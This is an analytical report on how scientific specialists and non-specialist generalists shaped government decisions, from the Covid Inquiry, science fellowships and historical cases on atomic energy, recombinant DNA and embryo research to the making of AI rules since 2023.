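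Many witnesses blamed "groupthink" for the shared mistakes. The Inquiry largely agreed, though it admitted that the word describes an outcome without explaining it. Two witnesses disagreed, including Jenny Harries, who ran the UK Health Security Agency. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, thought the finding reflected a wider problem in British science. If he is right, adding more scientists from the same circles would not have helped.

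The Inquiry also argues that a minister can benefit from a lack of expertise, but its example is poor support for this. In 2016 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, took part in an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic. When asked to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, supposedly to save more lives, he refused, and officials then wrote new procedures for such decisions. But Hunt had run the health department for four years by then, and his objection, which a doctor could also have made, was that a health secretary was usually the wrong person to decide. The story is a good argument for having ministers who are willing to say no. Hunt told the Inquiry that ministers had put far too little effort into understanding the danger from pathogens.

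The Inquiry recommended "red teams" of outsiders to look for flaws in plans. These should include experts, who can follow the technical material, and non-experts who are good at finding weak arguments. It also recommended a permanent independent body to oversee and advise on preparations. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, called this her most important recommendation, but ministers avoided committing to it in January 2025 (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

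### What ministers made of the advice

In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on decisions during the pandemic, Hallett (2025) concludes that SAGE worked well and gave high-quality advice under great pressure. Ministers often struggled to understand that advice. A former deputy head of the civil service said that many of them lacked confidence with technical material. Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, wrote in private notes that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was "clearly bamboozled" by a discussion of schools and could not grasp doubling times.

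Doubling times determine how much harm a delay does. If 1,000 people have a virus and the number doubles every three days, 16,000 will have it after 12 days. Someone who expects the first three days' increase of 1,000 to repeat every three days will predict only 5,000. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry cites modelling that suggests England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if the lockdown had begun on or just after 16 March 2020, about a week earlier than it did.

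It would be wrong to blame those deaths on the prime minister's arithmetic. Vallance's note about doubling times dates from July, four months after the decision, and the scientists were also slow. John Edmunds, of SAGE's modelling group, said that the group did too little work on lockdowns in early March because he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The modellers were trying to guess what ministers would tolerate, although ministers needed them to explain what each option would achieve. What Pielke calls an honest broker would have included lockdown among the options and let the politicians decide whether to reject it.

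Poor communication made this kind of guesswork more likely. Officials sent some groups vague questions and others questions too detailed to answer, often with very short deadlines. The scientists rarely heard what became of their answers, and one said the advice seemed to vanish into "a black hole".

#### One agreed view or several?

SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in its modelling group, thinks this gave ministers too few options. The choice of members narrowed the options further, because Vallance and Whitty at first invited people they already knew of, and modellers from two London universities dominated the modelling group.

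Van-Tam defends the single agreed view. He says that a prime minister with no scientific training, if given a range of opinions, would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person's judgement. This is a good argument, but it depends on the prime minister being unable to weigh the opinions. A minister who could follow the disagreement would gain from hearing it. Hallett accepts the single view for emergencies, but wants the minutes to state how confident the group is and why it is uncertain. Whitty agrees that SAGE should have done this from the start.

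Even a perfect account of the science would have covered only part of the decision. Ministers had no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury said it could not meaningfully model the overall cost of a lockdown. Yet ministers told the public that they were "following the science", or something similar, at half the 30 press conferences in the first month. Hallett concludes that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their decisions. It also exposed the scientists to blame for choices they had not made.

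#### Somebody to receive the advice

Matters improved after May 2020, when the Cabinet Office set up a Covid-19 Taskforce. Vallance said the government's questions got better over time. Two of SAGE's modellers joined the taskforce part-time, and from December the taskforce's head attended SAGE meetings. Vallance thinks a future crisis team should include, from the first day, people who know enough science to understand the evidence. Hallett also recommends a short course in scientific and modelling concepts for ministers and officials.

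The Inquiry had internal documents and a great deal of testimony, so its findings are far better evidence than the usual interviews with former advisers. But it studied only one emergency and cannot show how a cabinet with more scientists would have behaved. In its March 2026 response, the UK government acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy. The admission carried little political risk because a different party had been in power during the pandemic.

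### Assessment offices for legislatures

Congress has much less scientific help than the president, who can consult a council of outside scientists and whole agencies of specialists. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced about 750 reports. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The studies ranged from quick responses to detailed analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

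Congress stopped funding the office after the Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, wanted a smaller government, and closing one of Congress's own offices was a visible first step. Critics had also complained that the office's studies often arrived too late to influence the relevant votes.

The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), who has argued for reviving it, thinks a modern version would need closer to $100 million. For comparison, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI.

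In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team to take over the OTA's role. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Germany's parliament has had an assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it, so the parliament can draw on the institute's specialists without employing them all itself. It published a study of generative AI about six months after the launch of ChatGPT, which suggests that an assessment office need not be slow. (Britain's Parliament has had a science office since 1989.)

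Whether such offices lead to better laws is much harder to establish. A count of reports does not show that anybody acted on them, and most of the OTA's admirers want it back, which may bias their accounts. Comparing American laws from before and after the office closed in 1995 would not settle the question either, because control of Congress changed at almost the same time. The closest experimental evidence comes from Zelizer, who found that briefings on research won bills a few extra co-sponsors. A report might have more effect than that if it reaches a committee still writing a bill, but it will have less if nobody reads it.

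### Policy fellowships

An assessment office can tell a legislator what a technology does, but the legislator's own staff still have to turn that into a bill. Samuel Hammond, also of the FAI, says that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Policy fellowships are meant to place specialists alongside these staff.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs the oldest large fellowship programme. It sent its first seven fellows to Congress in 1973 and has since placed several thousand scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies, usually for a year or two. Agencies generally pay for the fellows they host, while scientific societies and other donors pay for most of those in Congress. The agency placements were therefore more vulnerable when the Trump administration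 cut the federal workforce in 2025.

Two newer programmes concentrate on technology. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The FAI instead teaches AI policy to conservative staff who already work in government. Its fellows keep their jobs, so they do not leave with the knowledge after a year.

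In Britain, "fellowship" can refer to two nearly opposite arrangements. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Policy Fellowships Programme Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes one that mostly sends policymakers to meet engineers. The programme has had 105 fellows since 2019, a third of them from central government departments. The rest include people from regulators, Apple, the Church of England and the Premier League. In 2025 its 20 fellows met 181 engineers to discuss problems in their own work, such as how to regulate nuclear sites or provide a mobile signal on trains.

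The scheme run by the science and technology department (DSIT) brings specialists into government instead. Its fourth group was due to start 12-month, part-time placements in autumn 2026. The brochure advertises 33 placements, in fields such as AI, quantum technology and engineering biology. One fellow is to produce material that explains pandemic science to officials without a scientific background, which is close to what Hallett recommended. The government has since decided to disband the department, so the scheme's future is uncertain.

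#### Would they have joined the government anyway?

The engineering academy's report relies on fellows' own accounts. Frank Hemmes, who heads enforcement at the energy regulator, says that without the fellowship he would not have volunteered to redesign how his team works. Tamara Finkelstein, who used to head the civil service's policy profession and now runs the academy, says that an engineer she met through the programme changed how she thought about a large construction project. Both accounts are believable, but they come from people who enjoyed the programme and agreed to talk about it. At least four officials in the report have left the British civil service, three for private companies and one to advise the government of New Zealand.

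Fellowship programmes that bring scientists into government often cite the number who stay. Suppose a programme selects 40 fellows from 200 applicants, and five years later 20 of them work in government. The programme could report that it brought all 20 into public service, but the selectors probably chose applicants who were already keen on a government career. If 16 would have found government jobs without the fellowship, it added only four. A survey of alumni would find 20 in government whether or not the fellowship made a difference, because it does not measure what the fellows would otherwise have done.

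The same selection effect applies here, and a larger survey would not remove it. Satisfied alumni may also be more likely to reply, which would make the results look even better.

A fellowship programme could test whether it leads more people to work in government by choosing fellows partly by lot. Selectors would first reject the weak applicants, then choose at random among the good ones and follow the careers of both groups. They would need roughly 90 people in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who work in government. A programme with 20 places a year would take four to five years to enrol that many fellows. This is slow but feasible, and it would be fair to applicants whom the selectors could not really tell apart.

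Even then, the result would be about careers, not policy. If more offices want a fellow than can have one, a programme could also assign fellows to offices by lot. Outside experts could then compare the offices' bills and amendments without knowing which offices had a fellow. In an office with four or five policy staff, one competent specialist might make a visible difference.

### Who pays for the fellows

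An outside organisation that pays a fellow's salary may gain influence over the office where the fellow works. Politico reported in 2023 that most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics said that the foundation, which had ties to leading AI companies, was steering Washington towards its own worries about AI catastrophes. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda. Politico also found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices.

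A funder can influence policy without giving fellows instructions. It can pay for fellows in AI but not in water pollution, or support a programme whose selectors share its outlook. Fellows may also hope to work for the funder or its allies later. The fellows as a group could therefore lean one way even if each of them is sincere.

Defenders can reply that Congress would not otherwise get disinterested advice. Transformer points out that when legislators lack technical staff, briefings from companies fill the gap. A slightly biased fellow may well be better than a heavily biased lobbyist, and a good fellow can warn the office when a lobbyist is misleading it. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government.

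However, a fellow looks like any other member of staff, so their outside backing is less obvious than a lobbyist's. Chung and Harbaugh's experiment suggests that this makes a fellow's bias harder to allow for. Offices should therefore at least disclose who pays their fellows. Disclosure would not show how biased a particular fellow is, but it would help colleagues decide which advice to check.

Kosar also asks why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress has the legal power to do so, and the cost would be tiny compared with the rest of the federal budget. He blames politics, because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff and few members want to argue with them. Congress would also struggle to match what AI companies pay, although many scientists accept low pay for a year or two of interesting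 work, as the fellowships show.

Public money does not entirely remove the problem. Britain's Open Innovation Team, a group of civil servants who find academic experts for departments, took its core funding from four universities when it began in 2016. It consults academics from any university, but those that pay get training, publicity and a seat on its partner board. The science and technology department reimburses fellows' employers with public money, but only up to civil service rates, and fellows remain their employers' staff. Applicants can qualify through techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and one of the placements concerns AI regulatory reform. Barring company employees from work that affects their employer would deal with the most obvious conflicts, but it would also keep some employees away from the subjects they know best.

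## Atomic energy, genetic engineering and embryo research

Historians can follow a single decision from the first warning to the final rule when the people involved left minutes, letters and diaries. None of the studies described so far does this. Seven well-documented decisions cover atomic energy, genetic engineering, human embryos and research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The records usually show who raised the issue, who drafted the rules and who decided, but any account of what would have happened without the scientists or without the generalists is informed guesswork.

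### Who should control atomic energy?

Two lawyers, General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted the first American bill on atomic energy, and scientists commented on it. The Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War, discussed the draft on 19 July 1945, three days after the first atomic test. According to the committee's minutes (Interim Committee, 1945), Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, and the chemist James Conant objected that military officers would hold four of the nine seats on the new commission. Royall replied that Congress would act faster if the bill gave the military a strong role.

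Conant also thought the commission would have too much power over university laboratories. The physicist Karl Compton suggested exempting experiments that released less than a set amount of energy. The committee agreed that the commission should have to define a limit of this kind, which lawyers working alone would probably not have thought of.

President Truman sent the bill to Congress in October, and it became known as May-Johnson after its sponsors. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were appalled. The bill still allowed military officers to run the commission in some circumstances, and anyone who broke the secrecy rules faced a fine of up to $100,000 and years in prison. Representative Andrew May allowed one day of hearings. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, scientists then went to Washington, opened a small office with one secretary,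 and won the support of the League of Women Voters, a trade union federation and the Farm Bureau.

May conceded a second day of hearings, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon's new committee spent much of that autumn learning nuclear physics with help from the physicist Edward Condon. Two government lawyers, James Newman and Byron Miller, drafted most of McMahon's alternative, which put five full-time civilians in charge. The Act that Truman signed in August 1946 had stricter secrecy rules than the scientists wanted and gave the military a liaison committee. But the House gave up its demand for a military member, Time reported, so the commission stayed civilian.

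Scientists were on both sides of this dispute, although people often describe it as a victory of scientists over soldiers. Bush and Conant testified for May-Johnson. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, three of the country's most famous physicists, also found it acceptable. The opposition came mostly from less senior staff at laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge. Both groups understood the physics. The senior men already had influence in government, while the others expected to spend their careers under the secrecy rules, and this probably explains the split better than any difference in knowledge.

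Without the scientists' campaign, Congress would probably have passed something close to May-Johnson, because the president, the army and the best-known scientific administrators all supported it, though Vandenberg might still have stopped it. The scientists had a good grievance, but they depended on the generalists for a bill, votes and allies outside physics. APS, the American physicists' society, concludes that the campaign shaped the next half-century of science in government. That conclusion is generous and comes from the campaigners' own profession, but the civilian commission was a real achievement.

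### A lawyer, a physicist and three businessmen

In January 1946 the State Department needed a plan for international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the lawyer in charge, saw that his committee lacked the time and skills, so it appointed a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, a lawyer who ran a public power company, chaired it. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist. The other three were a business leader and two senior men from industry, one of them a chemist.

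Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues worked on how to control atomic energy almost full-time for more than seven weeks and visited the atomic plants. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), they recall that they began far apart and expected only to list some options. They ended in complete agreement on the essentials of a plan.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If countries could run such plants under inspection, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was secretly making bomb material, whereas if only the authority could run them, any national plant would be proof of a violation. Drafting the proposal required someone who knew which activities were dangerous and someone who knew whether a public body could own and run an industry. Oppenheimer was well suited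 to the first job and Lilienthal to the second.

Although the board included a scientist, some readers misunderstood its report. It discussed "denaturing" atomic material to make it harder to use in bombs, and they took this for a complete safeguard. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, had to call in a larger group of scientists, who explained in a press notice that denaturing alone would not be safe enough. The notice appears with the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

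Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the revised plan. A better negotiator might have offended the Soviets less, but Stalin was already building a bomb and would probably have refused the original plan too. The board is the best example in these histories of a specialist and generalists thinking well together, but it changed almost nothing outside Washington.

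### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against it. All eight members present agreed, and the ninth was in Europe.

The advisers separated their technical judgements from most of their moral ones. In the main report they explained how the weapon might work, warned that only a full test could show whether it did, and gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. They put their individual recommendations in two signed annexes. Six members opposed ever building a weapon that could be used for genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi agreed that it was evil, but wanted to ask other countries, including the Soviet Union, to join in renouncing it. In Pielke's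 terms, the advisers were mostly science arbiters in the main report and open advocates in the annexes.

Their forecast for the American bomb was good. The United States tested one in November 1952, although with a design that nobody had thought of in 1949. The majority underestimated the Soviet Union, which they thought was far from certain to have such a weapon within a decade. The Russians tested a first version in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. Knowing physics did not help much in predicting what Stalin's government would fund.

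Lee DuBridge, one of the six, also doubted the military value of the hydrogen bomb. The area that an explosion destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys about 100 times the area. DuBridge thought that 30 atomic bombs could do the same job as one hydrogen bomb against any realistic target. The materials and reactor time for one hydrogen bomb would make about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the hydrogen bomb was only two to three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

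The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb. They told Truman in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not finally resolve the question themselves. Truman referred it to Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, all of them lawyers. The three met twice, and on 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal did so reluctantly. Truman approved this in a seven-minute meeting.

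*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that eminent scientists, including Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton, pressed for the hydrogen bomb as hard as the generalists did, so the decision to build it was not simply a case of generalists overruling specialists. Several scientists also changed sides. Fermi supported work on the bomb in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. Changes in his understanding of the physics can't explain all those reversals. The political situation and his view of what was right changed more.

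Acheson did consult Oppenheimer, but rejected his advice because he could not see how the United States would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by setting an example. This was a political judgment, and a lawyer was as entitled to make it as a physicist. A fairer complaint is that Truman barred officials and advisers from discussing the question in public. In a poll taken around the time of his announcement, 73% of respondents supported building the bomb, but about half of respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

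Oppenheimer's committee would not have started an all-out hydrogen-bomb programme in 1950, whereas Teller and Lawrence would have started one sooner. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee was basically right, because the United States could safely have waited. He may be right, but his argument depends on how the Soviet Union would have behaved, which people also disagreed about in 1949.

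### Genetic engineers write their own rules

Molecular biologists themselves raised the alarm about genetic engineering. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces it to a telephone call in June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, had heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to combine genes from a monkey virus with those of a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Pollack asked Berg what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

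By 1973 the techniques had become much easier. Scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy asked Berg for help. In July 1974 his small committee asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to write guidelines.

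About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and Berg chose the final list. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the participants did not formally discuss it. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, later regretted that no ecologists had attended.

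The biologists knew less about the danger than their reputations suggested. After one panel had drafted elaborate safety rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked its members which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little experience with them. Collins and Evans would predict this, since knowing how to join genes together does not make someone an expert on how diseases spread.

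A few generalists did influence the meeting. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and suggested that the secretary of labor might make the final decision on the rules. Fredrickson believes that this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The organisers stayed up writing a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the original call for a moratorium, and Stanley Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text whose final wording he hadn't seen.

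An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day and then proposed permanent guidelines. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, decided on them with help from a separate advisory panel that included a Harvard student, Margo Haygood, according to Takeshita, in *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules*. Fredrickson, a physician, also wrote the history, so he is partly judging his own work. He announced the guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the moratorium began.

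Scientists therefore raised the issue, drafted the rules and made the decision. Without them there would have been no pause, because nobody else knew that the experiments were possible. They also acted against their own short-term interests, which is hard to reconcile with the view that specialists always protect their field. But they kept most of the rule-making to themselves, and many hoped to keep Congress out of it.

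The guidelines were easy to correct, a quality Collingridge valued in policy. By 1977 experts had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous, and the NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. A law would have been harder to loosen, but it would have covered laboratories that took no federal money.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

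In the summer of 1976, Harvard's plans for a laboratory alarmed people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council voted 5–4 to request a three-month halt to the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and set up a board to review the risks.

In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had chosen a panel of local residents. He rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists because the disagreement was among biologists, few of whom could have come to the subject without a firm view.

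None of the board's members did research in biology, but calling them laypeople is a little misleading. The board included the city's health commissioner, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a public health nurse and a structural engineer. It also included two former councillors, one of them a businessman who had been mayor, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. At least two members may have known more about how infections spread than some of the experts at Asilomar.

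The board studied the NIH guidelines and heard from scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under those guidelines with some extra conditions, and the council made the recommendations law the next month, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. According to the National Library of Medicine, the conditions included special safety training and a place for laboratory technicians on each institution's safety committee. Technicians handle the material every day, so they have good reason to care about the rules and may notice when people ignore them. Most of the biologists at Asilomar employed technicians, which may be why they didn't think of this, though they easily could have.

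Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and George Wald, a Harvard biologist, disagreed about the research, but The Harvard Crimson reported that the board had impressed both of them. Wald praised its "sober judgement".

This episode comes closest to an experiment of any in these histories, because two very different groups reviewed the same risks within two years and reached similar conclusions. But the second group, the board, already knew the first group's conclusions. Its work showed that intelligent people can check and improve technical rules within a few months, but not that they could have written those rules from scratch. The board would also have had little to review if the biologists had kept quiet about the risks.

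### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. The technique also gave scientists human embryos to study outside the body, and Britain had no law about what they could do with them. In 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under Mary Warnock, a philosopher and former headmistress. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Anne McLaren, who had spent decades studying the development of mice, was the only embryologist.

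McLaren explained the biology to the others. In the first two weeks after fertilisation, most of an embryo's cells go on to form the placenta and other supporting tissue, and the embryo can still split into twins. At about 15 days, a faint line called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body will form. After that, twinning is rarely possible. Someone who thinks an embryo matters because it is an individual therefore has a reason to treat this point as important.

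The committee acknowledged that development is continuous and that no single stage is more important than the rest, so biology did not settle where to set the limit. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. Warnock wanted a limit in days rather than one tied to a stage of development, because anybody can count days and a court can easily tell whether a scientist has exceeded them. The committee recommended 14 days. As with the 50-nucleotide threshold for DNA screening, scientists can identify some sensible limits, but somebody else has to choose one.

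Even so, three members, including the neurologist John Marshall, opposed all research on embryos, so medical training did not produce agreement here either. Four more opposed creating embryos specially for research, and the committee therefore approved the practice by only nine to seven.

#### From a report to a law

Parliament was hostile to embryo research at first. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban it. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time. Medical organisations then set up a voluntary licensing body, while scientists and patients began a long campaign to change MPs' minds.

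McLaren played a large part in this. She also promoted the term "pre-embryo" for an embryo in its first 14 days. David Davies, who had served on the committee with her, accused those who used the word of manipulating language to win an ethical argument. McLaren had a scientific reason for using it, since most of the early cells never become part of the body. But the word also made research sound more acceptable to people who objected to experiments on embryos, so using it was close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy.

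In April 1990, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. Scientists may not keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The Act also set up a licensing authority and put a mixture of specialists and generalists into law. Its chair could not be a doctor or an embryo researcher, but people from those fields had to fill at least a third, and fewer than half, of the other seats. (Parliament revised this law in 2008, in the votes that Goodwin studied.)

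The committee might still have chosen a 14-day limit without McLaren, because an American government ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, but it would have found the limit much harder to defend. If Warnock and the other generalists had not been involved, scientists would have had only their own voluntary rules to set against Powell's bill. Many MPs would have seen those rules as self-serving, so a ban on embryo research in the late 1980s seems quite possible.

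The 14-day limit has lasted for more than 35 years, which its admirers cite in its favour, but for most of that time it was easy to follow because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for close to 14 days. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days. The licensing authority has since proposed doubling the limit to 28 days, so Parliament may soon have to decide whether the 14-day limit has a moral basis or was merely convenient.

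### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter pathogens to find out how a natural epidemic might begin. An altered pathogen could escape from the laboratory, or somebody could misuse the results. Experts disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused some of this work in 2012 and resumed it a year later, although they had not persuaded their critics.

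In the summer of 2014, after accidents at American government laboratories, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists called for limits on the research. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that existing precautions were adequate. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for certain studies of influenza and two coronaviruses, and asked researchers with other funding to pause such studies. In 1974, by contrast, the researchers themselves had called the halt.

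The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do next. Most of the board's members were scientists, but it also included people from security, law and ethics. The board had a consulting firm assess the risks and benefits, and had the philosopher Michael Selgelid write about the ethics. In 2016 it advised that most of the work could continue but that a small share needed extra review. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. The health department turned the guidance into a policy in December, and the pause ended.

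Under the 2017 policy, officials at the funding agency had to identify proposals that could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous pathogen and refer them to a panel in the health department. Very few proposals ever reached the panel. In 2023 auditors at the Government Accountability Office complained that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Referral depended on the phrase, so it mattered as much as Page's definition of a dangerous dog. The auditors did not need to be virologists to see the problem, but a virologist would have to help define the phrase, because predicting what a change will do to a virus is a scientific question.

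Critics also objected that the agency funding the research decided whether to refer it. This is a simple case of the shared-interest problem, and hiring more scientists at the agency would not have solved it.

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy requiring researchers and their institutions to check proposals first. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend dangerous research of this kind in the meantime. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The deadline passed in September without a new policy. By July 2026 the White House had issued one, and Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, was defending it. Bhattacharya is a physician and economist, and many who disagree with him are also scientists.

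The laboratory accidents would have made the news even if the scientists had not spoken out in 2014, but officials might have responded only with tighter safety procedures. The field could not agree on anything stricter than ordinary laboratory rules, so the research would probably have continued under those rules if generalists had not intervened. The generalists' measures have not been very stable, though. In 12 years, researchers have had to follow or prepare for a pause, two complete policies, an executive order and its replacement, and Congress has not written any of these into a general law.

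### Comparing the cases

| Decision | Who raised the issue | Who drafted | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | War Department, then project scientists | Lawyers, with scientists advising | Congress and the president |
| Plan for international control, 1946 | Scientists and diplomats | A lawyer, a physicist and three men from business and industry | The US government, then the United Nations |
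| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Physicists on both sides | Three lawyers, after advice from scientists | The president |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Molecular biologists | Mostly biologists | The NIH director, a physician |
| Cambridge rules, 1977 | Scientists and residents | A citizens' board | The city council |
| Embryo research law, 1990 | Doctors, scientists and the public | A mixed committee, then government lawyers | Parliament |
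| Pathogen research, 2014 to 2026 | Scientists on both sides | An advisory board and officials | The White House and the health department |

Scientists helped to raise the issue in every case, and they are hardest to replace in that role. A generalist could not have made Pollack's telephone call, for example. The generalists' contributions mostly concerned people and institutions, such as civilian commissioners, technicians on committees and a limit that a court could apply. The 1946 and 1990 Acts might not have passed without these contributions.

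Scientific advice carried the most weight when scientists mostly agreed, as they did at Asilomar. When they were divided, as they were over the hydrogen bomb and pathogens, politicians could choose which experts to follow. In those cases, it is not clear that a president with a physics or biology degree would have decided differently, since people with such degrees argued on both sides.

The NIH guidelines, the only rules that scientists both wrote and approved, were among the fastest to be completed. They came less than two years after a moratorium, while Britain took eight years to go from Warnock's appointment to an Act. But the NIH needed only its director's approval and Britain needed Parliament's, so the difference doesn't establish that scientists are quicker.

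#### Why these histories can mislead

Historians write about these decisions because they were dramatic. They rarely write about routine meetings where a ministry chemist corrected a bad definition, or where no chemist was present and the bad definition became law. Famous cases will therefore understate the value of specialists if they do most of their good in routine meetings, but overstate it if their worst failures are dangers they never mentioned.

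These cases also lack a control. Cambridge is an imperfect substitute for a 1975 without Asilomar because its board depended on the biologists' work. Every claim here about what would otherwise have happened is therefore open to challenge. Someone who thinks Vandenberg would have blocked the May-Johnson bill anyway can read the same documents and conclude that the scientists' campaign made little difference.

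Many of the best accounts come from people with their own records to defend. Fredrickson signed the NIH guidelines, and York spent years working on nuclear weapons. Hindsight also makes the Asilomar scientists hard to judge. Genetic engineering has not caused an epidemic, so they can look either wise or needlessly frightened. Fredrickson argues that what happened later should not count for or against them, because they had to decide with what they knew in 1975.

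A researcher could avoid some of these problems by listing every technology that national academies warned about over, say, 30 years and studying a random sample. The sample would include forgotten failures, such as warnings that led to nothing, and rules too dull for anyone to have written about. The researcher could then compare how often governments acted when specialists helped to draft the rules and when they did not. This would still not be an experiment, because governments may call in specialists for the harder problems.

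## Who has made the rules for advanced AI since 2023

In most of the main cases since 2023, generalists wrote or approved the binding rules on advanced AI, while specialists supplied definitions, tests and technical guidance. Official biographies show what the people involved studied and where they worked, and published texts and press reports show roughly who did what. Governments have not opened their files on AI rules, so nobody can yet follow these decisions from draft to draft, as historians can with the hydrogen bomb.

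### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they were training very large AI models and to share the results of their safety tests. It also commissioned the DNA screening framework that the White House science office released the following April.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the work. He had studied literature and spent his career in Democratic politics. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, has a doctorate in war studies and had written books on hacking and on AI in world politics. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, has a doctorate in applied physics and once ran NIST, the standards agency. Biden, who made the decision, trained as a lawyer.

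Buchanan would count as a non-scientist in a survey of STEM degrees, although he had spent years studying AI policy at Georgetown University. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he first joined the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. His research centre had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Horizon fellowships. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic.

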